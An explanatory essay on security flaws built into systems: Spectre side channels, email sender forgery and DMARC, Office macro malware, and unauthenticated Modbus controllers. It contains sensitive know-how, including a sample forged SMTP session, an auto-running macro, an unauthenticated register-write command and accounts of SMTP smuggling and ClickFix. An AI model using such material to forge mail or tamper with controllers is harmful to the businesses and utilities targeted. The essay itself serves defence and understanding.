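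The US Department of Defense later set thresholds for covert channels in its criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book and first published in 1983. The criteria treated a bandwidth above 100 bits per second as high and one below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, because some slow channels were built deep into a system's design and could cost too much to remove. In effect, the thresholds set a standard for how much risk could remain from a flaw that nobody expected to eliminate.

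Spectre attacks fall on both sides of these limits.

| Attack | What it read | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues (Spook.js) | Data in the same browser process | about 4,000 |
| SecurityWeek (VMScape) | Software running a virtual machine | 256 |
| OpenNET (Branch Target Reuse) | Linux memory, on Intel | 64 |
| Trujillo and Yan | Linux memory, on AMD | about 44 |
| Schwarzl and colleagues, 2026 | Another program on Cloudflare | up to 12 |
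| Earlier attack on Cloudflare's design | Another program | about 0.03 |

VMScape leaks data at 32 bytes (256 bits) per second, more than two and a half times the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate. The earlier Cloudflare attack was well inside the acceptable range, but a better technique made it 360 times as fast. A measured rate is the speed of the best attack anyone has built so far, and an attacker may build a faster one.

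The limits are also a poor guide to harm when the secret is short. At 1 bit per second, copying a long report would take weeks, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. The Orange Book also mainly addressed malicious programs written to send data out, while Spectre can leak data from an ordinary program that was not written to send any.

### Whether new processors could remove the flaw

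The strongest challenge to calling Spectre unfixable comes from proposals to change the processor. Ertl argues that speculation itself is harmless and that the leak comes from what it leaves behind in the cache and other hidden state. Processors already discard the results of a wrong guess. Ertl would have them also hold changes to hidden state separately until the guess is confirmed, and discard those changes if it was wrong. In the example above, entry 19,200 would never reach the cache, so the attacker would have nothing to time. The design would also have to stop wrong guesses from slowing other work by competing for the processor's resources, because an attacker could measure that slowdown too.

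If Ertl is right, Spectre can in principle be fixed without making processors slower. But the proposal is a position paper and does not present a tested processor.

Davoli and colleagues built a narrower defense, an instruction called `dfence` that holds back one chosen value until the processor has confirmed the guesses that the value depends on. Everything else continues at full speed. In their tests on cryptographic code, in which programmers had marked the secrets, average overhead was below 1%. Load hardening across whole programs had an overhead of about 150%, but that figure comes from a general benchmark, so the two are not directly comparable.

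The prototype, which runs on an experimental processor with the open RISC-V design, also covers less than Ertl's proposal. It protects against variant 1 and against attacks that exploit the order of reads and writes, such as variant 4. Attacks that exploit predictions of indirect jumps and returns, including variant 2 attacks such as VMScape, still need other defences. Programs also need the new instruction in the right places, so existing software would not benefit until someone changed or recompiled it.

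New chips are not necessarily better protected. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers found three commercial processors vulnerable to all the major variants and read Linux memory on one of them at 338 bytes per second. Software defences made for Intel and Arm processors don't transfer directly to these chips. The installed base explains only why old computers remain vulnerable. Companies likely sell new ones with the flaw for the reason Ertl gives, that customers pay for speed and few would give up much of it for protection against Spectre.

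### No known attacks and no attacks

Researchers have demonstrated Spectre many times, but there is little public evidence that criminals or spies have used it. Ertl wrote in 2023 that it is "hard to know" whether anyone had. A victim may see an intruder log in with a leaked password but never learn how it leaked. Ertl also cites a working exploit, found by Julien Voisin, that reads protected files on Linux. There was no proof that anyone had used it in an attack, but it was so widely available that Ertl would have been surprised if nobody had.

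Criminals have easier methods than Spectre, which is one reason to think that attacks are rare. An ordinary software bug may give them control of a whole machine at once, while Spectre yields a few bytes per second and often requires careful tuning for one processor. Ertl replies that a vendor can fix an ordinary bug at any moment, whereas Spectre remains. That would make Spectre most attractive to patient attackers, who are also the least likely to be caught.

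Browsers were more vulnerable to Spectre than published attacks suggested. According to Agarwal and colleagues, before March 2021 nobody had publicly shown a browser attack that read data the attacker could not otherwise get. The Spook.js attack then recovered passwords from a browser with Site Isolation turned on.

After the 2026 demonstration, Cloudflare's Workers team reported finding no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness. This evidence is more direct because the company can inspect its own service, but it covers only one provider and depends on the records the team could check. The demonstrated attack evaded the performance-counter detector, so a search that relied on the same signals could have missed a real attack.

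## Email spoofing: sender checks added to a protocol that had none

Criminals clearly forge email, while evidence that they use Spectre is hard to find. The line that names a message's author has been "trivially forged throughout the history of email", Herr and Levine (2026) write in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current standard for checking that line. People kept using email anyway, and engineers gradually added three checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which help a receiving server tell whether a message comes from the domain it names (the part of an address after the @ sign). For years few organizations used all three, partly because the strictest setting also blocked genuine mail.

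### Two senders in one message

Mail servers pass messages to each other using SMTP, a protocol published in 1982. Suppose a criminal owns the domain `crook.example` and wants to deceive Pat, who pays the bills at a shop. The criminal connects to the shop's mail server and sends the following:

```
EHLO mail.crook.example
MAIL FROM:<bounce@crook.example>
RCPT TO:<pat@shop.example>
DATA
From: Dana Lee <dana@supplier.example>
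To: Pat <pat@shop.example>
Subject: New bank details

Please pay this month's invoice into our new account.
.
```

The server answers the commands with short numeric codes, such as 250 for "OK". The full stop on a line of its own ends the message. The criminal never has to prove anything about Dana or the supplier.

The message has two sender addresses. The address after `MAIL FROM` is the envelope sender, which tells servers where to report a failed delivery. The address in the "From" line is part of the message itself, and Pat's mail program displays that one. Klensin, who called SMTP mail "inherently insecure" in his specification, also wrote that the envelope addresses and those in the message have "no inherent relationship". They can differ for good reasons. For example, a company that sends newsletters for a shop may want to receive the failure reports itself. The criminal could also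 have put Dana's address in both places.

Klensin thought that real security required digital signatures on the messages themselves, which a recipient can verify no matter which servers carried the mail. Tools for this, such as PGP, already existed, but they require people to obtain keys and use software that checks signatures. SPF, DKIM and DMARC require less work from users because the owner of a domain sets them up for everyone with an address there.

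### What each check does to the forged message

All three checks use DNS, the public directory in which the owners of domains publish technical information about them.

SPF, which dates from 2006, checks the computer that delivers the message. The supplier publishes a list of the network addresses allowed to send its mail:

```
v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all
```

This record permits only one address. The shop's server looks up the record for the domain in the envelope and compares it with the address of the connecting computer. If the criminal had written `supplier.example` in the envelope, SPF would fail. But the envelope names `crook.example`, and the criminal can publish a record for that domain that permits their own computer, so SPF passes and Pat still sees Dana's name.

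DKIM, from 2007, has the sending server sign the message with a private key and state which domain the signature belongs to. The receiving server checks the signature using the matching public key from that domain's DNS records. A valid signature shows that someone with the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts. The criminal doesn't have the supplier's key but can sign as `crook.example`, so DKIM passes too.

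DMARC, first published in 2015, requires at least one domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the domain the reader sees in the "From" line. Herr and Levine call this match alignment. Under the relaxed rule, `foo.example.com` matches `news.example.com` because both belong to `example.com`. The strict rule requires identical domains. Nearly all domain owners have found the relaxed rule sufficient.

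| Check | Domain it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | `crook.example`, in the envelope | Pass |
| DKIM | `crook.example`, in the signature | Pass |
| DMARC | `supplier.example`, in the "From" line | Fail, because neither domain above matches it |

What happens next depends partly on the policy that the supplier has published:

- `p=none` expresses no preference. The shop's server handles the message as it otherwise would, though the supplier can ask for reports about mail sent in its name.
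- `p=quarantine` marks the message as suspicious, and the server will typically put it in the spam folder.
- `p=reject` means that the supplier considers the failure a clear sign of misuse, and asks the server to refuse the message.

If the supplier has published no DMARC record, the third check doesn't apply, and the forged message has passed the other two.

Pat is well protected against this forgery only if the supplier publishes a strict policy and the shop's mail provider chooses to follow it. When both do so, they create a trust boundary around the supplier's domain name. But SMTP still lets anyone claim to be any sender, so for email as a whole the three checks are a mitigation.

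### Few senders signed up, and few receivers enforced

In *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, Hu and Wang (2018) scanned the domains of a million popular websites between February 2017 and January 2018. Only 44.9% had an SPF record, more than a decade after the specification appeared, and 5.1% had a DMARC record.

The work and the benefits fell to different organizations. The supplier has to set up the checks, but the shop avoids the loss. Setup can be a lot of work because the supplier has to find every outside company that sends mail in its name, such as a payroll or newsletter service. If it overlooks one, that company's genuine mail may be blocked. The work also achieves little if receivers ignore the results, and receivers gain little from checking if few senders publish records. According to Herr and Levine, many domain owners published extremely broad lists of permitted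 addresses because receivers rarely enforced SPF.

Hu and Wang also sent a variety of forged messages to accounts at 35 popular email providers to see which ones reached the inbox. Wang reports in *Re-examining Email Spoofing in the Context of Spear Phishing* that some got through at 34 of the 35. Even when the sending domain and the receiving provider both used strict settings, 13% of the forgeries reached the inbox. The researchers chose which messages to send, so this figure is not the share of criminals' forgeries that got through in 2018. But it shows that a provider could have the checks in place and still deliver mail that failed them.

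Few of the mail programs warned the reader, and warnings were even rarer on phones. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) also looked for user-side solutions to compensate for what it calls "defective server-side authentication".

### Forwarding and mailing lists

Much of the mail that failed the checks was genuine, so providers had good reason to deliver some of it. Herr and Levine give the example of a customer who tells a bank to write to `jones@alumni.example.edu`, an address that a university forwards to the customer's real mailbox. The message reaches the final mailbox provider from the university's server, which is not on the bank's SPF list, so SPF will probably fail. The DKIM signature usually survives forwarding. The standard therefore forbids domains with a reject policy from relying on SPF alone.

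Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often change messages, for instance by adding an unsubscribe footer. That can invalidate the author's DKIM signature, and the author's SPF record doesn't include the mailing list's server. A genuine message then fails DMARC.

This became a widespread problem in 2014, when Yahoo published a reject policy for its users' addresses. When a Yahoo user wrote to a mailing list, providers that followed the policy refused the copies addressed to other subscribers. List software often treats repeated refusals as a sign that an address no longer works and removes it. Subscribers could therefore be removed from a list because of a policy set by the sender's email provider.

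Mailing lists adapted by changing the "From" line. Some now show the list's own address as the sender. Others turn `bob@example.com` into something like `bob=example.com@user.somelist.example`, which passes DMARC because the domain belongs to the list. Either way, email loses a little of its usefulness because Bob's real address no longer appears as the sender. Klensin had warned against disabling useful functions for a "small margin of protection". But the margin may be large for a bank whose name criminals forge every day, and a bank's automatic notices rarely go to mailing lists.

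Herr and Levine recommend different settings for these two kinds of domain. A domain whose users may post to mailing lists should not publish a reject policy. If its owner wants one anyway, they advise spending at least a month on `p=none` and then an equally long period on `p=quarantine` to find out what would break. They also forbid receivers to reject a message solely because of the sender's policy, so a receiver with no other information has to treat `p=reject` as `p=quarantine`.

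These rules are part of the May 2026 revision, which made DMARC a formal internet standard. The 2015 version was only informational, which SIDN, the operator of the Dutch national domain, calls remarkable in *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security*. Herr and Levine don't expect the rules to be widely followed. They write that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that". Developers have spent a decade on methods that would let mailing lists leave the "From" line unchanged, but none is widely used.

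### Orders from a government and from mailbox providers

In October 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which gave federal civilian agencies 90 days to publish a DMARC record and a year to set its policy to "reject". The department could require this because it had authority over the agencies' security. The order made it harder to impersonate a government body such as a tax office, but it did not cover private companies.

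Large mailbox providers have no legal authority over senders, but they can refuse to deliver senders' mail. In 2022, Google began to require some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail. Kumaran (2023), a Gmail product manager, reports in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. Kumaran also announced stricter rules for bulk senders (those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses). Yahoo joined the effort.

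Since February 2024, Google has required bulk senders to use both SPF and DKIM, align at least one of them with the "From" line, and publish a DMARC record. A domain that qualifies as a bulk sender once remains one permanently, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Google introduced penalties in stages, starting with temporary errors that gave senders time to correct their settings. It scheduled rejections to begin in April 2024 and increase gradually, and it stepped up enforcement again in November 2025. Forwarded mail and mailing lists don't have to meet the alignment rule.

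Microsoft followed on May 5, 2025, with similar requirements for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer mailboxes. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* says that Microsoft sends mail that breaks the rules to the junk folder and may reject it if the problems continue. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains the rejection notice to senders.

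These rules gave senders a stronger reason to authenticate their email. A shop that didn't authenticate its newsletters had previously left most of the risk to other people, but now it might be unable to reach its own customers by email.

Valimail, which sells email authentication services, counted 2.5 million domains that adopted authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. Its article *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* also cites figures that Google gave to Forbes, including a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. If both figures describe the same decline, Gmail users still received about 143 billion unauthenticated messages that year.

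The figures are good evidence that senders adopted the checks, but weaker evidence about fraud. The number of unauthenticated messages falls when a real shop sets up DKIM, even if no forgery has been stopped. It also falls when a criminal authenticates mail from their own domain, such as `crook.example`.

The rules also leave gaps that matter to Pat. They accept `p=none`, so a bulk sender can comply without asking anyone to block forgeries of its name. They apply to high-volume senders, and Pat's supplier may send only a few dozen messages a day. They cover mail sent to personal mailboxes, but not to the business accounts that Google and Microsoft host. In replies to readers of *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, Microsoft said it excluded business accounts because those customers have "complex mail flows that can break DMARC". It said it accepts `p=none` because it wants to move to stricter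 policies over time without major disruption. The rules still help businesses indirectly, because any mail server can use the records that senders publish to satisfy Gmail.

### Forgeries that exploit differences between programs

Even a domain with a strict policy depends on several programs reading a message the same way. *Composition Kills* describes attacks that impersonate arbitrary senders without breaking the authentication. Suppose a message contains two "From" lines. If the program that checks DMARC reads the first and Pat's mail program displays the second, the message can pass the check as `crook.example` but appear to come from Dana. Herr and Levine exclude messages with repeated "From" lines from the DMARC standard because a receiver cannot reliably tell which domain's policy applies.

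Shen, Wang and colleagues, in *Weak Links in Authentication Chains*, also found ways to forge senders and reported them to the affected email providers. Eleven responded positively, including Gmail, Yahoo and iCloud.

A more recent attack, SMTP smuggling, exploits differences in how servers recognize the full stop that ends a message. An attacker with an account at a mail provider writes a message containing an ending that only some servers accept, followed by the commands for a second message. The provider's server passes everything on as one message, but the receiving server recognizes the ending and accepts the rest as a separate message, from whatever sender the attacker has written. This second message came from the provider's real server, so SPF passes for any domain that lists that server, and DMARC can pass as well.

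Researchers disclosed SMTP smuggling in 2023. *Email Spoofing with SMTP Smuggling*, a later study to which Gang Wang contributed, checked for the flaw in public email services, open-source mail software and security gateways. The study stresses the danger of shared infrastructure. Thousands of companies may list the same provider's servers in their SPF records, and a flaw in those servers could let an attacker impersonate any of them. Developers can fix this particular flaw by making servers agree on what marks the end of a message.

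### Frauds that pass every check

Other frauds work even when the checks have no flaw. The criminal could register `suppller.example`, with an "l" in place of the "i", and set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly for that domain. All three checks would pass because the message does come from it. Or the criminal could put the name "Dana Lee" in front of an unrelated address and hope that Pat looks only at the name. Herr and Levine state that DMARC addresses neither trick.

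A criminal who has stolen Dana's password can send the message from the supplier's own server, with a valid signature, and continue a real conversation about a real invoice. The supplier itself might also lie, for example by billing the shop for goods it never sent. The checks identify only the domain that authorized a message, so they don't verify which person there wrote it or whether its contents are true.

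The FBI calls many of these frauds business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive, colleague or supplier to get a company to send them money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center lists $3 billion in losses from it in 2025, second only to investment fraud at $8.6 billion. Total losses in the center's annual report exceeded $20 billion for the first time, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and business email compromise made up roughly 15% of them. Victims sent most of the money by wire transfer, the news site CyberScoop reports.

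The $3 billion includes losses from stolen accounts and lookalike domains, which DMARC was never meant to stop, so it doesn't measure the cost of forged senders alone. SecureWorld also describes criminals using AI to write convincing messages in an executive's style and to clone voices, and a phone call with a cloned voice doesn't pass through a mail server. In other ways the figure is too low, because it counts only what victims reported and leaves out forged messages that led to other crimes, such as the theft of a customer's bank password. The total could also stay the same while forgery of exact domains declined, if criminals switched to stolen accounts.

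## Office macros: from warnings to blocking by default

A message that passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC can still carry a harmful attachment. For about two decades, criminals often used Word or Excel files containing macros. For most of that time, Microsoft warned users about macros. In 2022 it began blocking them by default in files from the internet, and criminals largely switched to other methods.

### A document that contains a program

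Most macros are small programs that do repetitive work. This one updates a Word document's fields, such as dates and page references:

```
Sub AutoOpen()
    ActiveDocument.Fields.Update
End Sub
```

Word runs any macro named `AutoOpen` when someone opens the document that contains it. A law firm might put such a macro in its contract template to update the date. But macros, which are written in a language called VBA, can also delete files, send email and download other programs, with the rights of whoever opened the document.

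A person who opens a contract to read it thinks of it as data, but the file may also contain commands. SQL injection exploits the same confusion between data and commands. Parameterized queries prevent it by treating input only as data, which works because nobody needs a customer's name to contain SQL. Some people do need macros in their spreadsheets, so Office can't treat every macro as plain text without removing a function they use. Cohen's proof also implies that no scanner will pick out every harmful macro.

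Concept, which appeared in 1995, was the first macro virus to spread widely. When someone opened an infected document, its `AutoOpen` macro copied the virus into Word's global template, a file that Word loads every time it starts. The virus then replaced the "Save As" command with its own version, which infected every document the user saved that way. People shared infected documents in their ordinary work, and Microsoft accidentally shipped the virus to companies on a CD-ROM. Concept did no deliberate damage, and one of its macros contained only the remark "That's enough to prove my point".

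In March 1999, the Melissa virus used a Word macro to email the infected file automatically through Outlook to the first 50 entries in the victim's address book. The messages came from the victim's real account, so today's sender checks would probably have passed them. If five of every 50 recipients opened the file, and nobody received it twice, the sixth round alone would infect 15,625 people. The traffic overwhelmed mail servers, and some companies shut down their email until they could clean up.

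### Warnings, signatures and Protected View

Word 97 already warned users before it opened a document with macros and let them choose whether to enable the macros, but Melissa still spread. Once running, it also lowered Word's macro protection.

Office 2000 added digital signatures for macros. At its "High" security setting, Word ran a macro only if a developer had signed it and the user trusted that developer. According to Trend Micro's *Microsoft Rolls Out Office 2016 With Anti-macro Malware Feature*, Office disabled macros by default from the 2003 version on, yet many users still fell victim to malicious ones. One reason is that Office 2007 made unsigned macros easier to run. It disabled them at first, but users could turn them on from a message bar.

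Microsoft also made it harder for macros to copy themselves. By default, Office denies programs access to the part of VBA they would need to write new macros. Microsoft describes this as a way to hinder "self-replicating code". Later macro malware usually just downloaded another program, which might steal passwords or prepare the machine for ransomware.

Protected View, introduced in Office 2010, opens risky files in a sandbox where the user can read the text but macros cannot run. Reducing an AI agent's privileges after it reads untrusted content follows the same idea. But the user could leave the sandbox, and the document could contain instructions for doing so. A typical malicious file displayed a notice that its contents were protected, with instructions to click "Enable Editing" and then "Enable Content".

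In March 2016, Microsoft gave administrators the option to block macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from the internet. Employees could not enable the blocked macros, even if they followed the instructions in the document. Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* reports that 98% of threats aimed at Office used macros, though this counts detections, not successful infections. Microsoft's *Office 2013 can now block macros to help prevent infection* (2016) extended the option to Office 2013 that October. But the option was off by default, and Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* pointed out that it still was in early 2022.

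### How the Mark of the Web works

To block only macros from the internet, Office has to know where a file came from. It relies on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to downloads and email attachments. Suppose Pat at the shop saves an attachment called `invoice.xlsm`. Windows stores a short note alongside the file:

```
[ZoneTransfer]
ZoneId=3
```

Zone 3 is the internet. Zone 1 is the organization's own network, and zone 2 is for sites that someone has marked as trusted. When Pat opens the file, Office goes through a series of checks, which Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out:

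1. If the file is in a folder designated as a Trusted Location, the macros run.
2. If a publisher trusted on Pat's computer has signed the macros, they run.
3. If an administrator has set a policy, Office follows it.
4. If Pat enabled this file's macros before the 2022 change, they still run.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks the macros.

Before 2022, the last step showed Pat a yellow bar with an "Enable Content" button. Now it shows a security warning with a "Learn More" button that leads to an article. To run the macros, Pat has to find the file in Windows, right-click it, open "Properties", tick "Unblock", which removes the label, and open the file again. An attacker can still talk someone through those steps, but it takes more persuasion than getting them to click one button.

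The block restricts macros without fixing the underlying flaw. VBA can still do everything it could before, and Office still runs macros from sources it treats as trusted. Microsoft added a trust boundary based on where a file came from, so the protection depends on the label that records the file's origin. Windows can't store this label on drives that use the older FAT32 format, and files that the OneDrive sync program downloads don't get it. The change applies only to Office on Windows.

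### The reversal in July 2022

Microsoft announced the change in February 2022 and began giving it to preview users on April 12. In early July, a user named Vince Hardwick tried to reproduce the new warning, found that it no longer appeared, and asked about this under the announcement. According to The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks block Office macros*, a Microsoft representative replied that a rollback had started "based on feedback received" and apologized that it had begun before the company told anyone.

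On July 12, Microsoft said that the reversal was temporary and that it wanted to make changes to "enhance usability", according to ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022). Eight days later, Microsoft announced that it was resuming the rollout, as Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* (2022) reports. The only improvement Microsoft described was clearer documentation, for example on what to do with files on SharePoint or a network drive, and the block itself apparently did not change.

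The rollout restarted on July 27 and reached the slowest of the main update channels in January 2023. Publisher got the change a month later, and the planning program Project did not get it until August 2024.

### Why the default came so late

Microsoft could have blocked internet macros by default years earlier. Windows had labelled downloads since 2004, and the option from 2016 already used the label to block macros. Office even blocked internet macros by default on Windows 10 S, a locked-down edition of Windows released in 2017, according to Microsoft's *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S*.

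Many businesses depended on macros, which is the best explanation for the delay. In comments under the announcement, one customer, whose whole business was making Excel reports for clients, reported hearing complaints about the block every day. Another firm said it had bought a certificate to sign its financial model so that clients' IT departments would accept it. A third found that the same attachment from a colleague carried the label for some employees but not for others. Several of these comments date from after the rollout, so they can't have caused the July reversal, but they show what Microsoft risked by changing the default.

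Before blocking macros, an administrator can find out which departments use them and make exceptions, but a vendor that changes a default affects every customer at once, including many who have never heard of the setting. Still, the customers who most need a safe default often don't have an administrator. According to Microsoft's documentation, the policies for blocking macros work only in the enterprise edition of its Office subscription, so a small company on the business edition couldn't have used them.

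Warnings seemed to offer a compromise, since they left macros available and gave users a chance to refuse, but users did not refuse often enough. In a 2015 report quoted in CyberCureMe's *Now Microsoft Office 2016 can block macro malware attacks*, Microsoft observed that people had grown so used to clicking "Enable content" that they felt confident judging the risk themselves. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative said in TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* that history shows users will click on any warning. A person who needs macros in ten genuine spreadsheets a week learns to click "Enable content", and a malicious file shows the same warning.

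The reason Microsoft acted in 2022 is less clear. Its announcement cited ransomware, remote work and staff shortages during the pandemic, but macro malware had been a serious problem long before any of these. Microsoft declined TechTarget's request for comment on the change.

### The fall in macro attacks

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by the email security company Proofpoint, compared attachments the company saw before and after the announcements and found that the use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using container files (such as ISO disk images and RAR archives) or Windows shortcut (LNK) files rose by nearly 175%. Campaigns using shortcuts rose by 1,675%, so very few must have used them before. According to Computer Weekly, Proofpoint saw just under 70 campaigns with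 VBA macros in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022.

The comparison ends before most organizations had the block. Preview users got it in April, but the enterprise channels did not get it until October or later. Proofpoint believes that criminals were responding to the announcements, which gave them months to prepare. That is plausible, especially since Microsoft had also announced in October 2021 that it would disable XL4 macros, an older kind used in Excel. The 66% therefore does not measure how well the block worked.

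The data have other limits. Proofpoint sees only the mail of organizations that use its products, and these figures cover only campaigns its researchers analyzed by hand. They measure what criminals sent, not how many people opened it or how many machines it infected. One large group can also distort the totals. XL4 macros surged in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually busy. Proofpoint's *The Human Factor 2023* (2023) attributes more than 25 million messages in 2022 to that group, about twice as many as to the next most prolific group.

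Other organizations, however, recorded the same shift. IBM (2024) found that spam with VBA macros fell by 93% in 2023, with almost none after late March. IBM also sells security products, but it collects its own data, and by then the block had reached all the main update channels. The Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery* reports a 173% rise from 2021 to 2022 in incidents and malware submissions involving container files, an alternative to macros. Its figures come from a US information-sharing centre for state and local governments. It seems safe to conclude that criminals gave up on macros, though the size of the drop in any one year is less certain.

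### From disk images to ClickFix

Criminals first turned to container files because of a gap in the Mark of the Web. When a user downloaded an ISO file, Windows put the mark on the ISO but not on the spreadsheet inside it. Office then treated the spreadsheet as a local file and offered the old "Enable Content" button. The container could also hold a shortcut that started the malware directly, without a macro.

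Several other methods followed, including HTML smuggling, in which a web page attached to an email assembles the malicious file on the victim's computer, so that a mail filter has no finished file to scan. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023) and IBM describe how use of these methods rose and fell.

| Method | When criminals took it up | What happened next |
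|---|---|---|
| ISO disk images | First half of 2022 | Use fell after a Windows update in November 2022 |
| Shortcuts (LNK) | From February 2022 | Use peaked in June and September 2022 |
| HTML smuggling | June to October 2022, and again in February 2023 | Down 96% in 2023 |
| OneNote files | Early 2023 | Microsoft blocked dangerous embedded files in April 2023 |
| Links and PDFs | From December 2022 | Still common in 2026 |

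The attack methods that disappeared fastest were mostly those with few ordinary uses. As IBM notes, there is little legitimate reason to email a disk image, so a filter can treat every one as suspicious. Links and PDFs are too widely used to block entirely. Macros were somewhere in between, which helps explain why blocking them took so long and why Microsoft left so many exceptions.

Some criminals also went back to old bugs. The exploit IBM saw most often in 2023 spam used a flaw in Office's equation editor that Microsoft had patched in November 2017. It still worked on computers without the patch.

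By 2025, the most prominent successor to macros was ClickFix. In this attack, a web page shows a fake error message or a fake test for being human, with instructions to copy a command and paste it into the Windows Run dialog. Office has nothing to block because the attack doesn't use a document. Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix* explains that the technique also gets past email filters and browser sandboxes, because users run the command themselves.

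In 2025, ClickFix accounted for 47% of the cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team investigated how an attacker first got in (The Hacker News, *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps*, 2026). Palmer's *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (June 2026) reported that the security firm ReliaQuest also ranked it first. Both findings again come from vendors' own cases, but ClickFix tops Netskope's list too.

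Most email attackers no longer try to install malware. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) found that 94–96% of malicious attachments and other payloads were designed to steal passwords, typically through a fake sign-in page, and 4–6% delivered malware. Attackers can still use Word files without macros, for example to carry QR codes that lead to such a page. In June 2026, Word files accounted for 40% of QR code attacks.

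Many intrusions require no email or fake web page. Microsoft (2025) reports that 18% of the attacks its incident responders handled began with systems exposed to the web, and 12% with remote-access services.

### Did blocking macros work?

One reading is that blocking macros by default worked. Macros had been a mainstay of email attacks for almost two decades, and within about a year of the rollout they had nearly vanished from two companies' data. Most of the earlier warnings and settings had left the decision to the user, and macro malware kept growing. The block also made criminals work harder. According to CyberScoop, one group that had relied almost entirely on macros tried as many as six different attack chains in one month.

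The other reading is that criminals simply switched to other methods. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes how one group would adopt a new technique and others would copy it within weeks or months, so most of them didn't have to do all the work of inventing a replacement. ClickFix, like macros, relies on a person following a stranger's instructions. Microsoft (2026) still lists people as a heavily exploited way in.

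Choosing between these readings would require knowing how many infections there would have been without the block. None of these figures can show that, because they count attempts or investigated cases. ClickFix requires people to do more than click once on a yellow bar, so it may well fool a smaller share of its targets, but criminals can make up for that by reaching more people.

The first reading is stronger as a judgment of the block itself, because Microsoft restricted one function, most users lost little, and attacks through that function collapsed. The second is a good reason not to expect closing one route to reduce cybercrime overall, but it is a poor argument against closing that route. If Microsoft brought back the "Enable Content" button, criminals would keep using ClickFix and have macros as well.

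## Industrial control systems: isolation in place of secure devices

Microsoft could block macros with an update, but industrial controllers are harder to change. Most of them carry out any correctly formed command without checking who sent it. Operators have mostly kept the controllers and tried to stop attackers from reaching them. This works only if the controllers are actually isolated, and in 2026 attackers disrupted water utilities in several US states through controllers reachable from the internet.

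### How a controller takes orders

The most common industrial controller is the programmable logic controller (PLC). According to Tofino Security's *SCADA Security Basics*, PLCs replaced racks of relays (electrical switches), which were difficult to modify and maintain. With a PLC, an engineer can change how a machine behaves by loading a new program instead of rewiring.

Suppose a PLC controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, which is 500 cm deep. Many times a second, the PLC reads the water level and compares it with two stored numbers. It starts the pump when the level falls to 200 cm and stops it at 400 cm. In a control room several miles away, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects and displays readings from this site and others, and sends out the operator's commands.

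Many of these systems communicate using Modbus, a protocol from 1979. To raise the stopping level to 450 cm, the control room sends this message:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | 1 | Matches the reply to the request |
| Protocol | 0 | Identifies the message as Modbus |
| Length | 6 | Gives the number of bytes that follow |
| Unit | 1 | Selects the device |
| Function | 6 | Means "write one register" |
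| Register | 10 | Selects the stored number to change |
| Value | 450 | Gives the new number |

No field in the message identifies the sender or holds a password or signature. If a stranger sends the same message with the value 900, the controller stores 900, returns a copy of the command as confirmation, and pumps until the tank overflows. Security Affairs' *Internet-Exposed ICS Devices Raise Alarm for Critical Sectors* notes that attackers can read and change data on an exposed Modbus device without credentials. Modbus and similar protocols date from a time when control networks were closed, according to Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk*, so their designers could assume that anyone on the network belonged there.

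### "Insecure by design"

Peterson and colleagues coined the phrase "insecure by design" for this problem. Peterson (2013) applies it when a vendor intentionally adds documented features that let an attacker compromise a controller or the process it runs. The definition excludes careless programming. If an overlong message crashes a controller, the vendor can correct the code without breaking any legitimate function. A controller that accepts the value 900 from an unknown sender is working as its manual describes, so there is no faulty code to correct.

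Peterson therefore concluded, in a passage SecurityWeek quotes, that most individual vulnerabilities in control systems matter little. An attacker who can already reprogram a controller with a standard command gains little from a bug that allows the same thing, so patching the bug removes little risk.

Two control system specialists, Jake Brodsky and Joel Langill, thought it unfair to focus on the controllers. They wanted operators to consider the security of the whole system and reduce its risk to an acceptable level. Peterson called this approach "terribly wrong", because an attacker can also use any insecure feature that an operator wants to keep. That is true once an attacker reaches the controller, but Brodsky and Langill's approach depends on few attackers getting that far.

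### Basecamp and OT:ICEFALL

In Project Basecamp, six researchers looked for vulnerabilities in six PLCs and similar devices. They presented the results in January 2012 at a conference run by Peterson's firm, Digital Bond. Peterson's *PLC Security* lists backdoors, poorly stored passwords, and ways to change a controller's program or its firmware (the software built into the device). The affected vendors included GE, Rockwell and Schneider, according to CISA's *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors*, and the researchers had not coordinated with any of them beforehand.

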